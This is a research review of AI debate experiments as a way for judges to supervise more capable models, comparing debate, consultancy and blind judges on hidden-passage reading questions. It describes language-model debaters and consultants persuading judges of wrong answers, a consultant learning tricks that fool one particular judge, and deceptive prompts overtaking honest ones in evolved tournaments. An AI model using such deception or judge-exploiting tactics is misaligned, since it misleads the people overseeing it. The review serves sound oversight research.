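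A debate that rewards persuasion is only useful if persuasion favors the truth. To test whether it does, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four language models with varying amounts of best-of-*N* sampling or revision after criticism. They gave each debater an Elo rating, the system used in chess, in which a 100-point advantage means winning about 64% of the time. Researchers calculate these ratings from the judge's verdicts alone, so they can do so even when nobody knows the right answer.

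Debaters won more often when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew as their overall rating rose. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions. GPT-4-Turbo judged these debates more accurately when the debaters had higher ratings.

In consultancy, by contrast, extra selection for persuasiveness helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones, so judges became less accurate. This may be partly because companies train their models to be honest. Such models start out bad at defending falsehoods, but best-of-*N* sampling lets a consultant find deceptive arguments that it would rarely produce on its first try.

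That training could also make debate look more effective than it is. A model told to defend the wrong answer sometimes concedes, which makes the judge's job trivial and doesn't test whether debate exposes lies. Khan and colleagues used the most tempting wrong answer for each question partly to make concessions rarer, but they acknowledge that their results may not apply to models that are good at deceiving people.

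Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the model judge in the consultancy comparison agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge that believes almost anyone will do badly with a consultant who is wrong half the time, so some of the decline is due more to the judge than to consultancy. They consider the link between debater skill and judge accuracy ambiguous for debaters as strong as GPT-4.

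Human judges were less accurate when weaker models debated, which partly supports the tournament ratings. But their accuracy was almost the same with the two weaker debaters, whose ratings were 139 points apart. It was clearly higher with the main GPT-4-Turbo debater, which was rated only 62 points above the better of those two. Ratings based on persuading model judges are therefore only a rough guide to how well a debater persuades people.

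Longer debates didn't help either. Model judges did best after one or two rounds. After that, weaker judges got worse, and GPT-4-Turbo stayed about the same through six rounds.

### Verified quotes

In the hidden-information design, the judge cannot check what a debater says about the story. Verified quotes prevent a dishonest debater from inventing an alternative plot in which the wrong answer is right, which would leave the judge to choose between two consistent stories.

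In Khan and colleagues' system, debaters mark the text they are quoting. The software labels a quote as verified if it exactly matches text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. Judges are instructed to trust only verified quotes, but model judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

Khan and colleagues gave a GPT-4-Turbo judge three kinds of debate: quotes without arguments, arguments without quotes, and both together. Judges were most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotes lowered accuracy because the arguments helped the side defending the wrong answer. Parrish and colleagues saw a similar result when they added arguments to the snippets in their first timed experiment. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because they are closer to how people would really use such a system.

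Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey partway through the project, 81% said they too relied mostly on quotes to decide. In the error analysis for the final test, the honest debater's poor choice of quotes contributed to 67% of wrong verdicts in debates. Often the debater didn't use a line from the story that would have settled the question. In consultancies, the judge's failure to extract key evidence contributed to 74% of errors, so the pattern that Michael and colleagues found with human debaters also appeared with models.

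A matching quote only proves that the words are in the story. Arnesen and colleagues reproduce a debate about why a family is traveling together in space, in which one side argues that they want to colonize new planets and the other that they want to make money. The first debater quotes a character who plans to build a community and have as many children as they like. The second quotes a grandfather who boasts of having made a hundred million dollars and calls his relatives vultures waiting for him to die. Even if both quotes are genuine, the judge still has to work out which one is about the journey. This takes some reasoning, but much less than reading the story and looking for the evidence.

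Khan and colleagues noted that the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotes in 26% of the debates that judges got wrong, and required a large inference beyond the text in 14%.

### Training a judge at Anthropic

Selecting the best of 16 arguments does not change the debater. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes how researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried reinforcement learning instead, in which the debater learns from the verdicts.

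Two copies of a model based on Claude 2 each wrote one argument without seeing the other's, so neither could rebut the other. Earlier debaters at Anthropic had struggled to engage with their opponents over several rounds. The judge, another Claude 2 model, gave each answer a numerical score. The debater with the higher-scoring answer received the difference as a reward, and the other received the same amount as a penalty. Meanwhile, the judge trained on 1,586 questions with known answers. The team also trained a blind judge, which saw only the question and its two answers.

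| Stage of judge training | Judge who read the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| Step 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| Step 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Both judges were tested on 500 questions that neither had trained on. The blind judge got no better at them, so the other judge probably didn't improve by learning to spot clues in how right answers are worded. The other judge's lead over the blind judge grew from 6 points to almost 11.

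The rows differ only in how much training the judge had, and each figure averages over debaters of different strengths, so this improvement doesn't appear to come from better arguments, even though the debaters were training too. When Radhakrishnan plotted the judge's accuracy against the debaters' ratings, he found no strong effect. Judges did much worse when the dishonest debater was stronger, although the trained judge coped better than the untrained one.

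The blind judge's score of about 67% is surprisingly high, since guessing between two answers would give 50%. Clues in the wording or recall of the stories from training could explain it. Either way, a judge that starts at 67% has much less room to improve than one that starts at 50%.

### Training the debaters

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training debaters, rather than selecting among their arguments, can make a judge more accurate. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to imitate debates from the two earlier hidden-passage experiments, and then had it debate itself.

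At each of the model's turns, the researchers generated two speeches for the same side and continued the debate from each. After two turns the debate had branched into four endings, and the judge gave its confidence in the model's answer at each one. The reward for a speech was the average confidence at the endings it led to. Training then made the higher-reward speech in each pair more likely, by an amount that depended on the difference in reward.

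For two speeches with rewards *r*₀ and *r*₁, the model was trained to prefer the first with probability σ(7*r*₀ − 7*r*₁), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). If one speech led to an average confidence of 0.7 and the other to 0.5, the target probability would be σ(1.4), or about 80%. The standard version of this technique, Direct Preference Optimization, uses only which speech was better, so it would treat narrow and large wins the same.

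The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts from the earlier experiments. They trained it because the ordinary version agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even before the consultants were trained. The debates had only two turns, and the judge couldn't ask questions.

During training, the debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 points. The accuracy gain came from the debater learning to win, since nobody had trained it to make the judge accurate. A separate model trained as a consultant also became more convincing, persuading the judge about half the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

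After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this trend was barely significant, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first. The researchers also had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models. Success under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, so the consultant had apparently learned some tricks that worked on one particular judge.

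### How much does arguing back contribute?

Consultancy differs from debate in several ways, and Arnesen and colleagues used two new baselines to separate those differences. In ensembled consultancy, the judge separately assesses a consultant for each answer, and the software averages the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant sees the other's.

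| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Hearing a case for both answers accounts for 7 points of the 9-point gap in judge accuracy between an ordinary consultancy and a debate. Anything that happens between the debaters, including the effects of training against an opponent, accounts for at most the other 2. In a separate test, judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, in which rebuttal is impossible, as after two-turn debates.

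The original argument for debate relied on refutation, but refutation seemed to contribute almost nothing here. The debaters were small models that may have been bad at refuting each other, or the judge may have ignored their refutations. Human debaters might do better. Michael and colleagues used human debaters who could answer each other for as long as the judge wanted, but they didn't run a double consultancy, so nobody knows how much of their 10-point gap would remain if they had.

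### Evolving prompts for persuasion

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) improved the models' instructions without changing the models themselves. They began with 35 short prompts in seven families, which included logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. The prompts ranged from "You use logical deduction to win debates" to "You lie". In each of 20 generations, the prompts competed in debates about hidden passages, the weaker half of each family was dropped, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. To check that the selection worked, the researchers reversed it for one family of deliberately bad prompts.

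The researchers ran the process with two goals, persuasion and truth. When the goal was persuasion, a prompt advanced by winning debates. When the goal was truth, prompts advanced in pairs, based on how often the judge reached the right answer after reading the debates they produced. The debaters and judges were Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes, and the number of questions ranged from 3 to 100.

Prompts evolved for persuasion lost less accuracy between the training questions and new ones than prompts evolved for truth in 10 of the 12 conditions, by up to about 14 points. They often matched or beat the truth prompts on the new questions. Reedi and colleagues see this as evidence that competition develops skills that transfer, whereas optimizing for correct answers encourages memorization.

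A smaller drop doesn't always mean a prompt worked better, because the truth prompts often did better on the training questions and so had further to fall. The biggest differences came from very small sets of questions, and in a test of three, each question is worth 33 points. With 100 questions and the middle-sized model, the truth prompts were ahead by 1.6 points. The debates were probably easier too, because the researchers used the next wrong answer in the dataset's list instead of the most tempting one.

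The tournaments also show that a prompt can win without leading judges to the truth. In one run with ten questions, higher-rated prompts led to more accurate verdicts (a correlation of 0.89). But in a run with 100 questions, prompts based on logic led for most of the 20 generations before deceptive prompts overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues advise against using persuasion as the only goal because it can reward deception.

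### Debate compared with what?

These experiments don't share a baseline, and the size of debate's advantage depends heavily on which one a researcher chose.

| Experiment | Debate | Blind judge | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters and judges | 84% | not measured | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 88% | 60% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judge | 76% | 48% | 54% |
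| Radhakrishnan, trained judge | 77.7% | 67.0% | not measured |
| Arnesen and colleagues, trained judge | 77% | not measured | 68%, or 75% with both sides together |

The best-supported claim is that debate helps a judge who lacks the facts, and it rests on the comparison with a blind judge. Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both human and model judges in one experiment, and by almost 11 in another. Michael and colleagues had no blind judge, but their judges nearly always started close to 50%, so most of the rise to 84% must have come from the debates.

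The claim that debate beats an untrustworthy adviser rests on the comparison with consultancy. Debate's advantage ranged from 9 to 22 points and was largest for a model judge that was easily swayed. It shrank to 2 points when the judge also heard a consultant for the other side. Debate clearly protects a judge from hearing only one side, but there is much less evidence that making the two sides answer each other adds protection.

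Testing whether stronger debaters make judges more accurate requires comparing debaters of different strengths, which neither the consultant baseline nor the blind-judge baseline does. Khan and colleagues found that judge accuracy clearly rose with debater strength, Arnesen and colleagues found a small increase, and Radhakrishnan found no strong effect. Reedi and colleagues compared two ways of choosing prompts, so their results don't show that debate beats either a consultant or a blind judge.

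The experiments are also not fully independent. All of them used QuALITY, and Arnesen's team trained its judge and debaters on transcripts from the two biggest earlier projects. Kenton and colleagues found a similar advantage when they hid the text of reading questions, but not across other kinds of task. Khan and colleagues recommended hiding the passage in debate research partly because debate had not helped in their trials without a hidden passage.

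Stronger debaters exist now, such as the copies of Claude Opus 4.5 that Carro and colleagues used in an experiment without hidden stories. They might find dishonest strategies that the students and GPT-4-Turbo missed. Michael and colleagues raised this possibility about their own results and explained why rereading the transcripts couldn't rule it out. A reader would have to think of a better lie than the debater did, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest side could have exposed it.

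## Why did the two kinds of study reach different results?

Arguments did not help the judges in Parrish and colleagues' study, who could see the story, but debate beat consultancy by 10 points in Michael and colleagues' study, where the story was hidden from judges. Chance in a small sample probably doesn't explain the difference. Parrish and colleagues' released data from their single-turn study contain 1,472 pairs of opposing arguments. Three workers judged each question in each condition, giving about 4,400 judgments per condition. With that many judgments, chance would rarely shift the difference between two conditions by more than about two points. The real margin is somewhat wider because the same workers and stories recur, but a five-point benefit would almost certainly have shown up.

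The difference is therefore probably real, but hiding the story was only one of many things that changed between the studies.

### Rounds, questions and skimming

Michael and colleagues offer three reasons why their debates may have worked better.

The 2023 debates had no fixed end, so a debater always had to expect another round in which the opponent could expose a lie. Writers in the 2022 experiments faced one rebuttal at most. The prospect of another round might make speeches more honest, and it gives the judge more reason to believe a claim that the opponent leaves unchallenged. Later experiments give this explanation little support. Khan and colleagues stopped every debate after three rounds, so nobody could answer the last speeches, and their human judges still reached 88% accuracy. Extra rounds didn't help their model judges, and Kenton and colleagues also found that the number of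 turns had little effect.

Judges could also ask the debaters questions. Michael and colleagues ran a pilot without judge questions, in which debates continued until both debaters agreed to stop. Judges were sometimes left with basic confusions, and honest debaters often stopped too early because they overrated their own case. But Khan and colleagues found no difference between debates with and without judge questions. Their debates had a fixed number of rounds, so no debater could stop too early. The problems in the pilot may have come from letting the debaters decide when to stop.

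The last and most plausible reason is that a judge who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the snippets and arguments, and so pay the arguments little attention, while a judge who can't see the story has only the snippets and arguments. After debate failed in their trials without hidden text, Khan and colleagues came to the similar view that a judge who already has the relevant knowledge can disregard the transcript. By 2025 this had become a reason to hide the story, as Reedi and colleagues did so that the judge would have to decide on the quality of the arguments alone.

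The timings from the single-turn study fit this account. The median worker took only three seconds longer with the arguments than without them, although two arguments of the maximum length take about 40 seconds to read. The typical worker must have skipped most of the arguments or read them instead of the story, and this inattention can explain why average accuracy barely changed. However, it can't explain why the workers who said they had used the arguments were no more accurate than the rest.

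Michael and colleagues say that judges in both earlier studies had 90 seconds with the passage. That is true of the single-turn study, but Parrish and colleagues allowed five minutes per judgment in the two-turn study, and each judge made two judgments per question. At an ordinary reading pace, a judge could read about 7% of a 5,000-word story in 90 seconds and about a quarter in five minutes. The longer limit makes it harder to attribute the null result to time pressure alone. It somewhat strengthens the skimming explanation, since judges could learn much more from the story themselves.

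### Everything else that changed

| | Single-turn study, April 2022 | Two-turn study, October 2022 | Hidden-passage study, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for five minutes per judgment | Quoted excerpts only, no time limit |
| Who argued | 14 freelance writers | The same writers, plus new freelancers for the rebuttals | 19 people, 12 of them from a university debate team |
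| Replies to the other side | None | One | As many as the judge asked for |
| Judges | 194 online workers who had passed a reading test | 16 freelancers selected for accuracy | The same 19 people who debated |
| Feedback to judges | Right or wrong after each question | Bonus earned after each question | Right answer after each session, plus group reviews of mistakes |
| Judges' incentive | 15 cents, and 40 more for a right answer | Bonuses and deductions that depended on confidence, with the option to abstain | Hourly wage, and a leaderboard for accurate probabilities |
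| Questions | Any with a tempting wrong answer | Drawn from the same set | Most skimmers failed, all untimed readers succeeded, and a sentence or two of context wasn't enough |
| Comparison condition | Passage alone, and passage with snippets | Passage with snippets | A single consultant, wrong half the time |

Several of these changes favored the 2023 judges. They also worked as debaters, so they knew from experience how a dishonest debater picks quotes. The group met regularly to review debates that had gone wrong and discuss how to do better. Without being told to, the judges came to rule strongly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. The online workers who judged in 2022 had no such shared training.

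This probably isn't the main cause, because Khan and colleagues got an even higher score with judges who were not debaters and got no feedback during the final test.

The choice of questions is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Parrish and colleagues reread the arguments about four stories from the two-turn study, they noticed two kinds of question. In some, one answer was clearly true and the other clearly false, so the writer defending the false one had to lie or quote out of context. In others, such as questions about a story's mood, both answers could be right but one was better or more complete, and the two arguments tended to be about equally convincing. The researchers suspected that questions of this second kind made reading comprehension an especially difficult setting for debate.

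The filters that Michael and colleagues applied should have removed many questions with debatable answers, along with those that a sentence or two could settle. Parrish and colleagues' 2022 study had no rule against questions that could be settled so easily, and arguments add nothing when one snippet settles a question. Both filters would make debate look more useful, even with the same judges and the same access to the story.

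### Debate compared with quotes, or with a consultant

The most important difference is the comparison each study made, shown in the last row of the table. Parrish and colleagues measured how much arguments help a judge who already has the passage and the best snippets from both sides. Michael and colleagues measured how much an opponent helps a judge who would otherwise hear from only one adviser, who lies half the time. An opponent's arguments could help in the second case even if arguments don't help in the first.

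Michael and colleagues didn't test judges who saw only the quotes from each debate, with all the prose removed. Those judges might also have scored 84%, in which case debate would still have beaten consultancy by 10 points, but the arguments would have contributed nothing. Parrish and colleagues never tested consultancy. Their time-limited judges might have done much worse with one writer's argument and snippets than with both sides', and debate would then have looked like a success in the timed design too.

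Two teams have tested quotes separately from arguments while hiding the passage from judges. In the pilot for their two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues showed people either the snippets alone or the snippets with the arguments, and had them judge without a time limit before they could view the story. The paper reports how long these judges took but not how accurate they were. Khan and colleagues do report accuracy, but their judge was a model. As described above, it did best with quotes alone, in consultancy as well as debate. This matches the single-turn study, where people under a time limit did best with snippets and no arguments.

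In both designs, the available accuracy figures for this comparison show that excerpts chosen by two opponents helped the judge, while the prose around them did not. This suggests that much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of comparison. Debate may still be useful, because competition may lead each side to quote the passages that hurt the other. But that benefit is narrower than the one debate's supporters usually have in mind, in which an honest debater wins by refuting a false argument.

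This evidence includes no accuracy figures for people who saw only the quotes, not the story. People may be better than GPT-4-Turbo at discounting a smooth but empty argument. A simple first test would be to remove the prose from the transcripts that Michael and colleagues published and show the remaining quotes to new judges. This would slightly understate how much quotes can help judges, because the debaters chose them to accompany an argument. Debaters limited to quotes would choose ones that are easier to understand on their own.

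### How much room was there to improve?

A judge who can't see the story can get about 50% of answers right by guessing. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker uses 50% as the baseline for both debate and consultancy. The ceiling is 92.5%, so accuracy can improve by at most 42.5 points. Debate reaches 84%, a gain of 34 points, or 80% of the possible improvement.

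That figure depends on the baseline and the ceiling. Michael and colleagues estimated the ceiling and didn't measure the baseline directly. Khan's human judges scored 60% from the question and answers alone. The table shows how the share of the gap closed changes under other assumptions.

| Assumed baseline | Assumed ceiling | Closed by consultancy (74%) | Closed by debate (84%) |
|---|---|---|---|
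| 50% | 92.5% | 56% | 80% |
| 60% | 92.5% | 43% | 74% |
| 50% | 100% | 48% | 68% |

Timed judges started much higher than blind judges. With snippets but no arguments, they scored between 72% and 74% in 90 seconds and about 75% in five minutes. If the same ceiling applied to them, they could gain about 18 points, less than half of what a blind judge could gain.

The 18-point gap in the timed studies left plenty of room for debate to help. If arguments had closed 80% of that gap, the five-minute judges would have scored about 89%. They scored 73%, two points below the judges who had no arguments.

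It is fairer to count the snippets as part of the debate, since the quotes count as part of it in the hidden-passage studies. On the largest group of questions in the single-turn study, judges went from 68.0% with the passage alone to 71.7% with snippets and arguments, which closes about 15% of the gap to 92.5%. Limited room for improvement therefore can't explain the whole difference between the designs. Either the snippets and arguments overlapped heavily with what judges could find by skimming, or the judges couldn't use the added information in the time they had.

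These shares are only rough guides, and there are good reasons not to compare the raw percentages across studies at all:

- Michael and colleagues selected questions that had defeated most skimmers. The 2022 judges would probably have scored lower on those questions, which would have left them more room to improve.
- The two-turn study let judges abstain, and its 75% counts every abstention as a failure. If judges had flipped a coin instead of abstaining, the scores would have been about 79% without arguments and 76% with them.
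- The 92.5% ceiling comes from debaters' ratings of the questions used in 2023. Nobody measured how well untimed readers would do on the two-answer questions used in 2022.
- A percentage point doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Going from 50% to 60% cuts a judge's errors by a fifth, while going from 80% to 90% cuts them by half.

Michael and colleagues warn that their accuracies aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the gap between judge and debater was larger and the questions were sampled differently. The safest comparisons are between conditions within a single study.

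### An experiment that would separate the causes

The timed and hidden-passage studies differ in both time limits and access to the story. Michael's and Khan's judges couldn't see the story but had no time limit, while Parrish's judges could see it but had limited time.

| | Story hidden | Story visible |
|---|---|---|
| Short time limit | None of these teams tested this | Both 2022 studies |
| No time limit | Michael and colleagues' and Khan and colleagues' studies, and the pilot for the two-turn study | Untimed readers without arguments, when QuALITY was built |

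A better experiment would use the same questions, pool of judges and recorded debates in all four boxes. In each box, some judges would see only the quotes, some a consultancy and some the full debate. Researchers could use fixed transcripts written by language models, since Khan and colleagues found that questions from the judge made no difference.

Khan and colleagues limited debates to 900 words, which take almost four minutes to read. If one five-minute limit covers everything, judges who get the debate have about a minute left for the story, while judges who get only the quotes have much longer. The arguments might then seem harmful only because they left less time for the story. Judges should therefore read the transcript at their own pace and have a separate time limit for the story. In the conditions where the story is hidden, the time limit would have to apply to the transcript.

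The explanations predict different results. If judges who can skim the story don't need the arguments, the full debate should beat quotes alone when the story is hidden, with or without a time limit, and its advantage should shrink when judges can see the story. If time pressure is the problem, debate should also lose its advantage when judges are hurried and can't see the story. If the results differed mainly because the studies compared debate with different baselines, debate should beat consultancy under most conditions but never beat quotes alone. Judges with the story and unlimited time should do well whatever else they read, and their results would give the accuracy ceiling that the earlier studies had to estimate.

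The key quantity is an interaction, meaning the difference between two differences. To test the skimming explanation, researchers would calculate how much the arguments add to the quotes when the story is hidden and subtract how much they add when it is visible. This takes four groups of judgments, or cells, and the random error in all four adds up. If each cell has *n* judgments and accuracy *p*, the variance of the interaction is 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. To detect an interaction of size *d* with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each cell needs

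*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

With accuracy near 80%, detecting an interaction of 10 points takes 7.84 × 0.64 / 0.01, or about 500 judgments in each of the four cells and 2,000 in total. This assumes a variance of 0.16, close to the average of the variances Michael and colleagues report, which are 0.13 for human debates and 0.20 for human consultancies. Detecting a 10-point difference between two conditions takes only about 250 judgments per condition. Detecting an interaction of 5 points would take about 2,000 per cell.

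Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions in about seven months, so collecting 2,000 would be infeasible with people debating live but quite feasible with recorded debates between models. Khan and colleagues collected 953 human judgments in four weeks of testing and 6,476 over their whole project. The full design, with three kinds of transcript in all four boxes, has 12 cells and would need about 6,000 judgments at the same number per cell.

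Suitable questions are harder to find than judges. A judge can see only one question per story, and Khan and colleagues found just 200 questions that met their standards for human judges. At 2,000 judgments, each question would be judged about ten times, and answers to the same question tend to agree. The formula treats all judgments as independent, so 500 per cell is a minimum unless the design compensates for this overlap. Using every question in every cell, and having every judge work in every cell, would keep easy questions and skilled judges from favoring one condition.

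The number of judgments needed also depends on the comparison group. If judges in that group got neither quotes nor arguments, past results suggest an interaction of around 25 points, because debate raised accuracy by 28 points over a blind judge in Khan's experiment and by only 1 to 5 points over the passage alone in Parrish's. About 100 judgments per cell would be enough to detect that, but the test would mostly confirm that quotes from a story help people who can't read it. Including quotes in every cell would show whether the arguments add anything, but would require more judgments.

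## What does each restriction take away from the judge?

The proposed experiment would show which restriction changes the value of arguments, but not whether a judge under either restriction makes the same kind of mistakes as a supervisor of a much more capable system. That depends on what each restriction takes away from the judge, which is easiest to see on a single question.

### The alien ship and the bounty hunters

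Parrish and colleagues printed one randomly chosen question from their two-turn study, along with all of its arguments. It asks for the main concern of an alien ship that is carrying a group of people away. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to the ship's masters. The wrong answer is the same except that it names the bounty hunters pursuing them as the recipients.

The writer defending the right answer quoted the machine pleading with a passenger named Kane not to hurt himself, because its masters would be displeased. The writer then quoted it agreeing to return to the Moon after Kane threatened to kill everyone, and ended by claiming that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The opposing writer quoted the same plea and argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged.

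In the second round, the debater arguing for the bounty hunter answer quoted a line comparing the passengers to rabbits in a snare as evidence that the ship was a trap. The other debater repeated that the story has no bounty hunters and quoted the machine saying that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you".

The judges in this study could see the story for five minutes per judgment. A judge in the hidden-information design would have seen only the quotes and the arguments. The table shows how each kind of judge could check the main claims.

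| Claim | Judge with the story for five minutes | Judge who sees only quotes and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The ship wants its passengers unharmed | Click the snippet and read around it | Rely on the verified quote |
| The masters want to question and examine them | Click the snippet and read around it | Rely on the verified quote |
| The masters are probably bounty hunters | Look for other hints in the story | Weigh the inference from the quotes |
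| The story never mentions bounty hunters | Look through the text for the phrase | Trust the writer, or see whether the opponent produces the phrase |

The two designs differ most on the last claim. A quote can prove that something is in the story, but proving that something isn't there would require the entire story, so a judge without the story has to take the claim on trust.

An opponent makes that trust more reasonable, because one quote containing the phrase would refute the claim. Suppose a judge starts with a 50% probability that the phrase is absent, and an opponent would find and quote it 90% of the time if it were there. If the opponent doesn't quote it, the probability that it is absent rises to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. If the opponent would find it only half the time, the probability rises to 67%. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge learns nothing from the lack of a refutation.

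Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who can't rely on their debaters' skill should rule only when one side has given positive proof of its case. This would protect the judge from false claims that something is absent, but it would give up some of the power that Irving and his coauthors wanted from debate, since in their version an opponent's failure to refute a claim counts as evidence for it.

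The judge with the story can quickly check whether the word "bounty" appears, but a story can contain bounty hunters without using the word, for example by describing strangers who collect a fee for each prisoner. Ruling that out takes a proper reading, which five minutes doesn't allow. So the timed judge also has to trust the writers to some extent about whether an idea is absent.

### What hiding the story leaves in place

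A judge who can't see the story can still think for as long as they want. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the software also listed all the quotes next to the transcript in the order they appear in the story, to help judges see how they fit together. This left judges with less to keep track of and put in order than people normally have when following a long argument.

The evidence was also short and local. Each round could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story, and a debate usually came down to a few claims that a line or two could support. In their error analysis, Michael and colleagues labeled some debates as difficult to follow even for an attentive judge, and some questions as requiring large inferences beyond the text. Each label applied to 4% of the wrong verdicts in debates, or about one debate. Khan and colleagues used a similar label for large inferences and found more,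 at 14%. In both the debates and the consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran, judges much more often missed a clear argument from the honest side, one they could have followed if they had paid attention.

Verified quotes gave judges a source of information they could trust completely, but few real questions have anything like it. If a system claims that two chemicals react dangerously, based only on what it absorbed in training, the software has no text to match. Michael and colleagues propose adding program interpreters for debates about code, web links for open-ended questions, and perhaps real experiments for unsettled science. These would confirm more facts, but they don't check inferences in general. An interpreter shows what a program does with one input, so a debater who claims that the program works for every input still has to give an argument, and the judge still has to follow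 it.

Hiding the story creates a knowledge gap but barely affects the judge's ability to reason. It is quite a good model of a supervisor who lacks documents that the system has read.

### Knowledge that doesn't fit in a quote

Hiding the source text from the judge is a poorer model of other kinds of missing knowledge. Michael and colleagues point out that a debater may know something that no short list of quotations could show, such as a complex pattern learned from many examples. They call this inductive knowledge. Their examples are expert intuition, knowledge of a language and practical know-how. A native speaker of English knows that "a lovely little old house" sounds right and "an old little lovely house" doesn't, but few could state a rule, and no single sentence would prove it to someone who doesn't speak the language.

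In the hidden-passage experiments, the evidence for the right answer is somewhere in a 5,000-word story, and a debater who finds it can quote it. A doctor who thinks a shadow on a scan looks wrong, after seeing tens of thousands of scans, can't quote that experience. The debaters would have to show the judge a large sample of scans or ask the judge to trust them. Michael and colleagues say that researchers may need to test debate on questions about such knowledge or find another way to extract it. The Anthropic agenda that Radhakrishnan describes in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* aims to let the judge learn anything that the debater "could fully justify to the judge", which also leaves out knowledge the debater can't justify.

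The design also captures only part of the problem of true but selective evidence. Both writers in the alien ship debate quoted the machine's plea accurately, but one used it to support a false answer. In debates, the opponent can correct this kind of deception because both sides have read the same short story in full. Michael and colleagues note that critics of adversarial trials complain of lawyers keeping evidence secret to ambush the other side. Their own debaters had no secret evidence, but two systems drawing on a whole scientific literature might each miss what the other has left out.

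The experiments also score only the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose which true claims to present and how to frame them. A judge could pick the right answer but come away with a distorted picture of everything else, and the accuracy figures wouldn't change.

Finally, a judge of an unfamiliar story has no opinion to overcome. Michael and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a supervisor may come to a question with a strong view that is wrong. Carro and colleagues included such views in their experiment on little-known technologies, where about half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. A judge with a false belief needs a different kind of help from one who only lacks a fact, because they must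 also be willing to give up the belief.

### What a time limit takes away

Five minutes is too short for a person to read a 5,000-word story, so the limit restricts reading more than reasoning. In the pilot for the two-turn study, the 16 better judges first read the opening arguments and snippets with no time limit, taking a median of 73 seconds, and then the counter-arguments, taking 56. They then had up to five minutes with the story but used a median of 117 seconds, and a quarter of the responses took 54 seconds or less.

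Nobody reads a story of that length in two minutes, so the judges must have been looking things up. Most stopped well before the time limit, so the limit didn't end their search. In a survey after the pilot, many judges said they relied on the snippets, more to rule an answer out than to rule one in. Several admitted to choosing the more detailed answer. These are habits of people who want to decide quickly, and a longer limit might not have changed them.

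Psychologists have used deadlines for decades to study what people can do without careful thought, and they have had the same difficulty separating reading from reasoning. Much of this work tests dual-process theory, which holds that people first produce a fast, intuitive answer and sometimes correct it through slower, deliberate reasoning. If the theory is right, a deadline should prevent the correction.

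A 2005 experiment by Evans and Curtis-Holmes supports this. People judged syllogisms, deciding whether a conclusion followed logically from two premises. One example is "All flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises would also hold if roses were something else that needs water. People tend to accept such conclusions anyway, which is known as belief bias. Those who had to answer within 10 seconds showed substantially more belief bias and made fewer logically correct decisions than those with no time limit.

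On its own, this result suggests that a deadline makes people reason worse. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, tested the idea more directly by asking each person to answer every problem twice, first immediately and then with no time limit. Across four online experiments, 419 people each got eight syllogisms and eight problems about proportions. In one proportion problem, a study includes 995 engineers and 5 professional boxers, and one randomly chosen member is strong. Most people guess that this person is a boxer, although an engineer is far more likely. Intuition and logic pointed to different answers in half of the problems, as they do in this one, and to the same answer in the other half.

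The researchers tried to keep people from reasoning before their first answer. In the first experiment, they only asked for the first answer that came to mind. In the second, they set a 3-second deadline, because 52 other people who just read the problems and clicked on an answer at random took an average of 2.9 seconds for the proportion problems and 2.6 for the syllogisms. In the third, people had to remember a pattern of four dots while giving their first answer, which ties up the short-term memory that deliberate reasoning needs. The fourth combined the deadline with the dots, and people had to remember the pattern during the second answer too.

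The table gives the percentage of right answers on the problems where intuition and logic conflicted, calculated from the published counts.

| Condition for the first answer | Proportions, first answer | Proportions, final answer | Syllogisms, first answer | Syllogisms, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be quick | 30 | 36 | 39 | 42 |
| 3-second deadline | 30 | 36 | 44 | 44 |
| Dots to remember | 38 | 45 | 49 | 54 |
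| Deadline and dots | 36 | 43 | 52 | 54 |

The deadline didn't make first answers worse. Guessing would bring accuracy toward 50% on problems with two options, so extra guessing could explain the higher scores in the lower rows. Bago and De Neys argue against this explanation because people still did well on the problems where intuition and logic agreed. However, they discarded every trial on which people missed the deadline (12% in the second experiment), and people may have most needed to think on those trials.

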